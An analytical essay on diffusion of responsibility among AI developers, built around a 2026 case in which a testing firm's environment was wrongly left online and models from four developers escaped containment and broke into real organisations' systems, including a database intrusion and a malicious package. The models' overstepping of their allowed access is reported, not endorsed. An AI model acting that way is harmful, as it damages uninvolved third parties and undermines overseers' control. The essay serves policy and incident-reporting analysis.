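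The same failure can happen inside a company. If an engineer at A finds the fault and emails security, legal and the policy team, each team may assume that another is dealing with it. *Prosocial priming and bystander effect in an online context* examines whether diffusion of responsibility could explain why people don't respond to requests emailed to several people at once. If ten employees at each of the four developers know of the fault, 40 people could pass the news on, and each can assume that one of the other 39 has done it.

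A company that fully intends to report can still fail to do so because of hand-offs. Suppose the news has to pass from the engineer to security, from security to legal and from legal to the authority, and each step has an 80 per cent chance of happening. The report then reaches the authority only 51 per cent of the time. If all four developers work this way independently, the authority hears nothing about 6 per cent of the time, even though none of the companies is relying on another. Making one person responsible for the report from start to finish would help, but that person's managers could still decide to leave the matter to B.

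Pluralistic ignorance may be at least as serious for companies as for people in a bar. Company A can see that B, C and D still send their systems to the same testing company, but it can't see the worried messages their staff send each other. The four could reassure one another for months just by carrying on as usual.

I think the developers' situation is closer to the seizure experiment than to the fights on camera. In a street fight, bystanders can see the victim, the harm and one another. The developers work separately, with no obvious sign of an emergency. Unlike the students in the experiment, they can talk to one another, but that only helps if they do.

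A company's own records would be much better evidence than any of these comparisons. Suppose a company usually reported a fault within two days when it thought nobody else knew, but took three weeks to report equally serious faults that its rivals also knew about. Diffusion of responsibility would then be a likely explanation, especially if the company's internal emails mentioned that its rivals could report the faults. A slow report on its own would be much weaker evidence, because the company might have misjudged the danger, feared the publicity or lost the email about the fault.

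## Four developers and one faulty test environment in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google were in nearly the same position as A, B, C and D. All four tested models with Irregular, a start-up in Tel Aviv with about 45 employees. Irregular's test environment was supposed to have no internet connection, but it did have one, and models from all four companies used that connection to break into strangers' computers. Anthropic made this public on 30 July. Google confirmed its part seven weeks later, after a newspaper had found out.

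Most of what outsiders know about the case comes from journalists and from these five companies, which had reasons to present themselves favourably. A US senator's letter to Meta is an official document, but it contains questions and no findings.

### What the models did

The tests check whether the model can steal information that testers have hidden in an invented company's computers. The testers often switch off some of the model's usual safeguards to find out what it could do for a criminal.

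Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test in which the engineers chose a company name without noticing that a real, little-known website already used it. Most models attacked the fake company, but a few went online and attacked the real one. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. In the most serious case, Claude got into a database with several hundred rows. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

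OpenAI (2026) described a break-in at one website. Meta also reported one victim, an outside service. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

The breaches were spread over a longer period than some reports suggest. Anthropic's first three cases go back to April. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, a short summary from November, dates Meta's breach to early July. It also mentions a fourth Anthropic case from January, which the company added in September.

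| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models escaped a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its own records, stops its cybersecurity tests and finds three breaches |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular and contacts the organisations that Claude entered |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI about its breach |
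| Late July | Irregular tells Google and Meta about theirs |
| 30 July | Anthropic tells the public |
| 4 August | OpenAI tells the public |
| 5 August | The Information reports Meta's breach, and Meta confirms it |
| 14 August | Irregular publishes its account |
| 18 September | Google confirms its breaches after a *Wall Street Journal* report |

### Hugging Face and the "single issue"

Reports conflict on whether Irregular was involved in the Hugging Face breach. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* includes it among the breaches centred on Irregular. Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, mention Hugging Face and then say that the incidents at all three companies involved Irregular, which could give readers the same impression.

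The Irish Times is almost certainly wrong about this. OpenAI says that the Irregular incident was separate, and The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?* describes the Hugging Face attack as part of an internal OpenAI test. OpenAI's models escaped that test by exploiting an unknown software flaw, whereas Irregular had left the connection open. The two events are linked only because OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

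Irregular says all the later disclosures concern the same underlying issue as Anthropic's, and that this issue originated in a single test scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account that its three breaches happened in three different scenarios. The open connection may be the one issue behind all the breaches, but it led to several break-ins. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) relays a complaint from Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, that Irregular had made several compromises sound like one.

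### Four groups that needed to know

The duties to tell people about these breaches fell to different parties. The middle column below gives a moral judgement and does not describe what the law required.

| Whom to tell | Who had the duty | Was it met? |
|---|---|---|
| The organisations entered | The developer whose model got in, together with Irregular | Apparently yes in most cases, but unclear for Meta |
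| The authorities | Each developer, for its own breaches | Google says it told them; unclear for the others |
| The other developers | Anthropic, then Irregular | Yes for these four, within days |
| The public | Anyone who knew, for the fault; each developer, for its own breaches | Quickly for the fault, late for Google's breaches |

The organisations whose systems were entered had the most urgent need to know. The two that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything. Either the developer or Irregular could have told the affected organisations, so each could have left it to the other. Anthropic set out to contact all three organisations in its own case itself, and was still trying to reach one of them when it published.

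The other companies were vaguer. OpenAI wrote that affected third parties "were notified", and Irregular wrote that it had ensured this. Heather Adkins, Google's head of security engineering, said, "We ensured the three entities were made aware." None of these companies said who had made contact, though that doesn't matter if the duty was only to make sure that somebody did. Meta's first statement, as Griffin and Metz report it, doesn't mention telling the service that Meta's model had entered it.

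The four developers' first announcements add up to eight organisations, but the true number is probably lower, because Irregular says models from several of its customers were involved in the incident with the unlucky website name. Even if Anthropic had already warned the website's owner about Claude, a warning from OpenAI would have been useful, because the owner also needed to know what OpenAI's model had done there.

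It is harder to tell whether the developers informed the authorities. The Business Times reports that a Google spokesperson said Google had, but it doesn't name the authority or give the date. Anthropic's and OpenAI's statements don't mention reporting the Irregular breaches to any authority, though the companies may have done so privately. Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta in her letter of 7 August whether it had told any federal agency and, if so, which one and when. So the last developer to tell the public may have been as open with the authorities as any of the others.

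Telling the other developers is the duty most like the report in the four-developer example, because one message could prompt all the other steps. Anthropic sent that message to Irregular four days after starting its search. Irregular, which knew who its customers were, told OpenAI two days later. Irregular says it also fixed the fault before Anthropic went public. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular then cut off internet access for every model it tests.

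Within about a week, one developer acted, the fault went away and the other three found out. That is about as good an outcome as A, B, C and D could have hoped for. The main doubt is whether Irregular had other customers with the same problem. Martin (2026) asked the company in early August for *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, and a spokesperson declined to go into details. At least one more affected customer, Google, had not yet come forward.

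The public needed to know about both the fault and the individual breaches. Anthropic's announcement was enough to reveal the fault, but not what Gemini had done. OpenAI announced its breach six days after hearing from Irregular. Meta confirmed its breach on the day Mann reported it in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Meta may have been about to announce it anyway, but Google had decided it didn't need to announce Gemini's.

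Irregular said it had timed its account to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Google commented five weeks after that account. Perhaps Irregular didn't count Google as relevant, or Google had said it didn't intend to comment. Either way, a reader in August could reasonably have concluded that every affected developer had already commented.

### What the developers knew about each other

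By the end of July, all four developers knew about the fault. After Anthropic's announcement, each could also be fairly sure that the others knew, because the story was in the news and Anthropic had publicly urged other developers to check their own tests.

It is less clear what each knew about the others' breaches:

- **Anthropic** worked with Irregular on its review, but its statement doesn't say whether it knew that Irregular had told OpenAI the day before.
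- **OpenAI** knew by 4 August that other developers had had related incidents in the same test environment, because Irregular had told it so. It didn't name them, so it may or may not have known about Google.
- **Meta** referred on 5 August to similar cases that other companies had already reported, which doesn't show that it knew of any unreported ones.
- **Google** could read about the other three in the newspapers by 5 August.

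Google therefore knew much more about its rivals' breaches than the public knew about Google's. None of these statements shows that any developer knew exactly what Irregular had told another, or when.

### Was anyone waiting for someone else?

The conditions that make diffusion of responsibility likely apply quite well to the fault, but less well to Google's own breaches.

| Condition | Telling the public about the fault | Telling the public about Google's breaches |
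|---|---|---|
| One act is enough | Yes | Yes |
| Acting is costly | Yes | Yes |
| The others seem able and informed | Yes, once Irregular had told them | Irregular was, and other developers may have been |
| Nobody can see whether the others have acted | No, announcements are public | No, announcements are public |
| No role or rule singles anyone out | Largely true | No, Google's model did it |
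| Blame would be spread | Yes, with much of it on Irregular | Partly |
| Delay does no visible harm | Yes, after the fix | Yes, after the fix |

Most of the theory's conditions held for the fault, but Anthropic went public three days after telling Irregular. The theory is only that these conditions make inaction more likely, so Anthropic's disclosure doesn't refute it. The developers also had very little time to wait for one another. If Irregular told Google and Meta on the same day as OpenAI, Anthropic published only about a day after all four developers knew.

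Google had seven weeks to announce its breaches and little reason to think that doing so was someone else's job. Only Irregular was well placed to announce them instead, and it said that it was waiting for its customers out of respect for their own processes. If Irregular believed that the announcement was Google's to make, it wasn't necessarily trying to avoid the burden of making it.

Late or separate disclosure does not show that anyone was relying on someone else to act. For example, none of the companies' statements mentions anyone at Google expecting Irregular to handle the announcement.

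### Other reasons for Google's silence

The earlier rule for reporting, *q* × *L* > *c*, helps separate the possible explanations. A developer that relies on others thinks *q*, the chance that nobody else will report, is small. Google might instead have thought that *L*, the loss a report would prevent, was small, or that *c*, the cost of reporting, was large.

Google's stated reason is about *L*. It saw no need for public disclosure because its models had not damaged the companies, it told the Guardian in an article carried by The Irish Times. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) gives another version of the reason, that Google's safety checks had worked as intended. Adkins said that the model stopped in all three cases, and *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) adds that it reportedly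 retrieved no information.

This reason has some merit. Claude got into a database and spread harmful software, and EconoTimes reports that Meta's model changed a website's database. If Gemini really did stop before getting in, Google had less to disclose than its rivals. Google had also made sure the three companies knew, so a public announcement would have done little more to protect them.

But Gemini got into real systems before it stopped, either by guessing a password or by using credentials it had found online, so it is odd to describe this as safety checks working as intended. One of Anthropic's models also stopped after identifying its target as real, and Anthropic disclosed that case anyway. Other developers and the public can learn from a near miss even if the affected company needs no further help.

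Bad publicity would explain the silence through *c*. The Irish Times reports that disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI led Senator Bernie Sanders to demand that they pause development. Two days after Meta's confirmation, Blunt Rochester sent the company 18 questions, many of them in several parts. Google had time to see all this and might well have wanted to avoid it. However, Google has not given this as its reason, and the facts are also consistent with it sincerely thinking the breaches were too minor to announce.

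Staying silent also risked bad publicity, since Irregular and the three companies already knew. By September, Constantin (2026) had written a timeline in which Google came last, in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. She also argues that the story is about what the models can do if it is told as four developers losing control of four models, but about managing a supplier if it is told as one badly configured test environment. A joint announcement in early August would have presented it as a supplier problem from the start, and might have been less painful for everybody.

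If each developer had only its own incident to report, that would explain why there were four announcements. Each company knew its own models' records best, and may have felt that it shouldn't reveal a rival's breach. In that case the developers shared no duty to announce the breaches, so there was no diffusion of responsibility. But this doesn't explain why Google took so long, because a developer with sole responsibility for an announcement would not be waiting for a rival to make it. Google's own view of the damage and its fear of publicity are better explanations of the delay, and both may be true.

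### The check that nobody made

The best candidate for diffusion of responsibility in this case is the period before anyone knew about the fault. For months, neither Irregular nor the developers noticed that the test environment was online. Either side could have checked, and one successful check would have been enough. Irregular therefore shared a one-suffices duty with each developer, and each duty involved only two companies.

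Reading a sample of the records afterwards would have been an unreliable way to find the problem. Someone who read 1,000 random test runs out of Anthropic's 141,006 would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing one of the six break-ins. Testing the internet connection beforehand would have been far easier. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert quoted by Semafor, described cutting off the internet as one of the "basic control measures".

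Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular, and says both could have prevented the breaches by checking the connection or watching the tests more closely. Each company may have left the check to the other, but this account would also fit if both had been careless or if someone had chosen the wrong setting in a hurry. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, cited time pressure, according to EconoTimes, and Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours to run its tests.

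The companies' remedies would help in any of these cases. Irregular plans to write down the set-up and assumptions of each test with its customers, so that each side knows what the other expects. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees with testers on isolation, monitoring and who tells whom when something goes wrong. In its first statement, Meta attributed the mistake to Irregular alone. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a good rule for a check like this one, because a second check is far less trouble than another break-in.

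## Rules that say who must report

A legislature can assign the duty to report the next shared fault to one developer, identified by its role, such as the testing company's biggest customer. If that is B, the legislature has picked one of the four efficient solutions to the volunteer's dilemma, and B has reason to report even without a fine, because the others will leave the reporting to B.

A law could instead require all four developers to report and fine any that don't. In the volunteer's dilemma, A saves 20 units by staying silent if another developer reports. If A is sure to be fined 30 units for staying silent, it loses 10 units instead, so it is better off reporting whatever the others do. This removes the dilemma, but the authority gets four reports when one would be enough.

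To avoid duplicate reports, the law could release any developer that knows another has already reported. This is called discharge, meaning that one agent's duty ends because another has already done what was required. One report is enough if the developers can see each other's reports, but otherwise each must still report.

The law could also let the developers choose which of them reports, and make the rest responsible again if that developer fails to report. If they can't agree on one, the law needs a default, such as a duty on all four.

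Companies sometimes miss deadlines or decide to risk a fine. Suppose each developer required to report fails to do so 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The table compares the four rules with the mixed equilibrium, in which the developers count only their own losses. The last column includes the cost of the reports.

| Rule | Average number of reports | Chance that nobody reports | Average loss to the world |
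|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 12% | 150 |
| B must report | 0.9 | 10% | 118 |
| All four must report | 3.6 | 0.01% | 72 |
| All four must report in turn, unless they see that another has | 1.0 | 0.01% | 20 |
| The four choose B, and the others find out if B fails | 1.2 | 0.01% | 24 |
| The four choose B, and the others don't find out if B fails | 0.9 | 10% | 118 |

Naming B alone is hardly safer than having no rule, because nobody steps in when B fails. A duty on all four protects outsiders well even if the developers know nothing about each other's reports. The cheaper rules are just as safe only if the developers know who has reported. (If all four follow the same bad legal advice, their failures won't be independent, and every figure of 0.01 per cent is too low.)

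Releasing developers from the duty once another has reported also gives them a reason to wait. If A has 15 days to report and a report from B on day 10 would release A, A may wait until day 15. If all four developers do this, strangers' computers stay exposed for 15 days and the authority then gets four reports at once. A law that releases developers this way therefore needs a short deadline.

### Two laws from outside AI

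Section 15(b) of the US Consumer Product Safety Act, which appears in the U.S. Code under *Substantial product hazards*, requires manufacturers, distributors and retailers to report dangerous products. If all three learn that a kettle can catch fire, each must "immediately inform" the Consumer Product Safety Commission unless it has "actual knowledge that the Commission has been adequately informed".

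A shop that is 98 per cent sure the manufacturer has reported the kettle doesn't have actual knowledge, so it must report the kettle itself or confirm that the manufacturer has. A report that leaves out the risk of fire doesn't release anyone from the duty, because it doesn't adequately inform the Commission. Each company therefore has good reason to ask the others for copies of their reports.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission's (2014) regulations repeat the release and give distributors and retailers that neither make nor import the product a separate procedure for meeting their duty. The regulations also treat a company as knowing what it would have learned by taking due care, so a retailer can't escape the duty by leaving customers' complaints unread.

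California Penal Code section 11166(h) applies to people, such as teachers and doctors, who must report suspected child abuse. If two or more of them jointly know of a case, they can agree that one of them will make a single report. Anyone who knows that the chosen person has failed to report must then do so.

The two laws differ when someone doesn't know whether a report has been made. Suppose a teacher and a school nurse agree that the nurse will report, and the teacher hears nothing more. Under the Californian rule, the teacher needn't act unless she learns that the nurse has failed to report. A rule like section 15(b) would require her to act, since she doesn't know whether the nurse has reported.

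Rival developers often hear nothing from one another, so the stricter rule seems safer for them. A law could combine the two rules by letting the four developers choose B to report, but releasing A, C and D from the duty only when they receive a copy of B's report. Letting them recover the cost of their own reports from B if the copies don't arrive in time would give B an incentive to send them promptly.

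The Penal Code also makes reporting an individual duty, and telling a supervisor doesn't count as a report. A similar rule for AI would help with hand-offs inside companies. The engineer who found the fault couldn't fulfill her duty by emailing the security team, though she would need legal protection if her managers wanted her to keep quiet.

### What the AI rules require

As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). China's rule requires companies to report illegal content to the government. California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) that September (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December.

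| Rule | Who must report | What they report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice | Providers that have signed it | Serious incidents involving their models | The same | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
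| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | The authority in the country where the incident happened | At most 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

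In the EU, a provider is roughly the company that develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market under its own name. Models with systemic risk are the most capable general-purpose models. High-risk systems are systems with sensitive uses, such as hiring or marking exams. Their providers will have to follow Article 73 once the Act's rules for high-risk systems start to apply. A serious incident is one that leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

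Providers can voluntarily follow the code of practice to show that they meet duties such as the one in Article 55. The code adds a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025. Meta refused, but Article 55 still applies to Meta's models if they pose systemic risk.

California's law covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Any frontier developer must report, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says that only large frontier developers must, which appears to be a mistake. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

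A critical safety incident in California is one of four things:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

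The committee describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Ordinary break-ins therefore fall far below California's threshold.

### Who would have to report the shared fault?

None of these rules clearly requires A, B, C or D to report that the testing company's environment is online, because the duties begin only when something has happened and the fault is only a hazard.

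| What A knows | Must A report it? |
|---|---|
| The test environment is online, but no system has misused the connection | No |
| A's system read a stranger's database | Not in California; perhaps in the EU |
| B's system read a stranger's database | No |
| B's model has a dangerous flaw, but has harmed nobody | No |
| A lost control of its frontier model, and somebody died | Yes |

The EU answer in the second row depends on how serious the breach was and whether the Act covers a model that A is still testing. The owner of the database may have a clearer duty than A. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues point out in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that Europe's data protection law requires organisations that control personal data to disclose a breach within 72 hours. But the owner can't do this until it discovers the break-in or somebody tells it.

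The AI rules require each developer to report incidents, but mostly those involving its own models, where it was already clear who should report. No particular developer has to report the fault that all four know about, so the volunteer's dilemma remains until the fault causes enough harm to trigger the rules.

These rules also don't require developer A to report a hazard in a competitor's model, even if A discovers that B's model will help anyone make a virus. A may be able to report an actual incident, because California's reporting channel is open to the public as well as developers, according to the California Legislature. But A may hesitate to accuse a rival, and the authority may wonder whether A is trying to protect the public or take B's customers.

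Article 26 of the EU AI Act contains a better model for shared knowledge. A company that uses a high-risk system must tell the provider about a serious incident immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the company can't reach the provider, it takes on the provider's reporting duty, so the duty has a backup. This works along a supply chain, but it doesn't settle which of four rival developers with the same supplier must report.

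The testing company would be the natural one to report, because it controls the environment, knows its customers, and can tell them all at once. None of the rules in the table names it, because it doesn't develop the models. A law could require testing companies to report dangerous faults to the authority and send every customer a copy. Customers that received the copy would be released from their own duty to report. If no copy arrived, every customer that knew of the fault would have to report it. In the breaches of 2026, such a law would have put the duty first on Irregular and then on the four developers.

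### Sharing warnings voluntarily

Developers can tell one another about hazards that no law requires them to report. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

Suppose A uses the Forum to tell B, C and D about the faulty test environment. B, C and D can then protect themselves, but the authority still doesn't know about the fault. All four developers now have close to common knowledge of it, and in the mixed equilibrium there is a 12 per cent chance that nobody reports it. A rule requiring whoever tells the Forum to tell the authority too would discourage A from telling the Forum. It would be better for the Forum's staff to send the report and divide the cost, so that each developer bears 5 units. The developers would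 have to agree beforehand that none of them could veto the report.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose a wider exchange. Developers would tell governments, independent experts and each other about incidents, near misses and dangerous capabilities, while commercially sensitive details about how they build their models would go only to governments. A developer would receive information from the others only if it contributed some itself. (Two of the paper's ten authors worked at Google DeepMind, and its first author, from the University of Toronto, did the work there, so the proposal comes partly from a company that would take part.)

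This condition discourages free riding on the exchange as a whole. A developer that never contributes loses access to every warning, which could easily outweigh the 20 units it saves on one report. But A can satisfy the condition by contributing something else and still leave B to report the shared fault. The condition may also keep a warning from a developer that needs it. If D hasn't joined and its model has the same flaw, D's customers are in danger too.

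Flaws that affect several developers' models are a good test of these schemes. In 2023, researchers found strings of text that got around the safeguards of several companies' chatbots. Wei and Heim distinguish flaws like this, which are conditions that can lead to harm, from incidents. A flaw may exist for months before any incident triggers a reporting duty. One person can warn all the affected developers, but each has to fix its own model.

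Computer security has long had a way to pass on such warnings. Gailmard and colleagues recount that after the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, the US military's research agency and Carnegie Mellon University set up a coordination centre to study software flaws and work with businesses and government. Someone who finds a flaw in several companies' software can send it to a coordinator, which contacts the companies. A coordinator for AI flaws could do the same and name one party to tell the authorities. Its staff would also know which companies had received the warning.

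Other proposals combine voluntary reporting with legal duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends mandatory reporting for certain incidents, voluntary reporting for the rest, and a channel for the public. It also recommends an independent board to investigate significant incidents. Gailmard and colleagues likewise recommend requiring developers to report only narrowly defined, severe events at first, because regulators who receive too many vague reports could miss the serious ones.

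A narrow legal duty suits an authority with a small staff, but it would leave a fault in a test environment that has caused no obvious harm to voluntary reporting, where developers are most likely to wait for each other. CSET found that voluntary reporting in US healthcare missed incidents. One remedy is to also require developers to report a short list of hazards before any harm occurs, starting with failures to isolate a dangerous test.

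### Duplicate reports, legal risk and not looking

The three unnecessary reports in the four-developer example waste 60 units because every report contains the same information. Real duplicate reports can be more useful. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between wildlife and aircraft in which air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of all reports and added information to another 7 per cent that other people had also reported. Similarly, A may know what its model did with the open connection while B knows when the connection first appeared. The authority could ask one developer for a full report and the others for short additions.

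Legal risk is harder to avoid. If A reports the fault, it may have to admit that its own system broke into somebody's computer. Wei and Heim warn that the threat of fines can deter voluntary reporting, and find that few reporting systems both produce safety lessons and hold companies responsible.

Gailmard and colleagues describe a US aviation system that shields people who report from civil liability and from enforcement such as suspension of a pilot's certificate. A similar shield would make reporting less risky for AI developers, but it shouldn't excuse the harm. Otherwise, A could ignore a known danger for months and escape punishment by reporting it just before it became public.

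California reduces the risk of embarrassment by keeping reports confidential. According to CalMatters (2025), the public can't obtain them through records requests, and the lawmakers and governor who receive them may see versions without trade secrets. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will report on the incidents.

A rule that releases developers from reporting if they know of an earlier report is harder to apply when reports are confidential. If developer B can't see developer A's report, B can't know that its own is unnecessary. The authority could solve this by telling all affected developers that it has an adequate report of the fault, without naming who sent it. B would then know enough to be released.

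Requiring companies to report the faults they find can also make them less willing to look. Suppose A can check its records at a cost of 1 unit and has a 10 per cent chance of finding a fault. If it must report any fault it finds, and reporting costs it 20 units, the expected cost of checking rises from 1 unit to 3. A selfish developer that expects to save only 2 units by checking will no longer check. Lawmakers can respond by requiring regular checks, or by adopting the product safety rule that treats a company as knowing what it would have found by taking due care.

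### When everyone knows who is responsible

Some evidence suggests that identifying the responsible company doesn't make it act. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied the AI Incident Database, a public collection of mostly news reports about AI harms. The database's editors had tagged reports of a response for 48 of its 962 incidents.

In 45 per cent of all incidents, one known organisation both developed and used the AI system. Responsibility should have been especially clear in those cases, yet they made up only 33 per cent of incidents with a response. Incidents in which neither the developer nor the user was known made up 9.4 per cent of the total but 29 per cent of those with a response. These figures imply that about 4 per cent of the first group and 15 per cent of the second received a response.

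This seems to conflict with the idea that a duty needs a known bearer, but the study is a poor measure of whether responsible companies act. Richards and colleagues found that 97 per cent of the tagged responses weren't official responses from the developer or the organisation using the system. When those parties were unknown, the responses came from people such as victims, parents and lawmakers. In one case, after someone circulated fake nude images of pupils at a New Jersey school, the response included a police investigation and new bills. The higher figure therefore shows that people demanded action, not that an unidentified culprit was more likely to take it.

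The sample is also small, and editors collected the incidents mainly from English-language news. Thirty-three per cent of 48 incidents is about 16, and chance alone could explain the difference between that and the 22 one would expect from the database as a whole.

Only five of the responses in the study were official and proactive, and none said much about what the company had learned. Some companies blamed others. When an algorithm for detecting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson pointed out that customers could adjust it.

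These companies were known, but in general no rule required them to respond to the database or explain what had happened. Seven of the incidents with responses involved harm to users by an organisation that had both developed and deployed the system. In three of those, authorities held the organisation to account, including under existing trading and data laws. In the other four, the responses mostly lacked substance. Seven cases are too few to establish much, but they suggest that a specific, enforceable duty matters more than being publicly known.

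A company's response may also depend on how much power the harmed party has. Richards and colleagues think organisations may be better placed than individual users to demand a serious response. After Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016, the company published a blog post promising to improve, but when it harmed an organisation in a later incident, it launched an investigation within a month.

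### What the bearer needs besides a name

Suppose the law names B as the developer that must report in a missing hero dilemma, where B would lose 20 units by reporting the fault but only 10 if nobody reported it. B will report only if it faces a fine for silence, loses less by reporting, or cares more about outsiders. If the authority has a 20 per cent chance of discovering B's silence, the fine must exceed 50 units to make reporting worthwhile. If legal protection and a simple form reduce B's loss from reporting to 8 units, B will report without a fine.

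SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation. That may not deter a company with billions of dollars in revenue, although the damage to its reputation might deter it more. Other people also need a way to discover that B has stayed silent. LawAI notes that whistleblower protections apply because breaking the Californian rules violates state law. An employee may be the only person outside B's management who knows that it should have sent a report.

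B can't report a fault at the testing company if the company never tells B about it, so the law should also give B access to the relevant records. One person at B should be responsible for getting the report to the authority and should be allowed to send it without waiting for every manager and lawyer to approve it. The first report can be short, with gaps for B to fill later.

The authority must then be able to use the report. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Anthropic had secured a $4 billion investment from Amazon. Naming B achieves very little if B's report goes to a small office and nobody reads it. Investigators can learn a great deal from one well-documented failure. Richards and colleagues describe a study of a fatal self-driving car crash that identified 24 detailed sources of risk, using reports that included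 those of public investigators.

B may fail to report even if it has enough money and information and the support of a competent authority. The authority should therefore confirm to all four developers that it has received an adequate report. If A, C and D have not received this confirmation by Friday, each should have to write to the authority on Monday.
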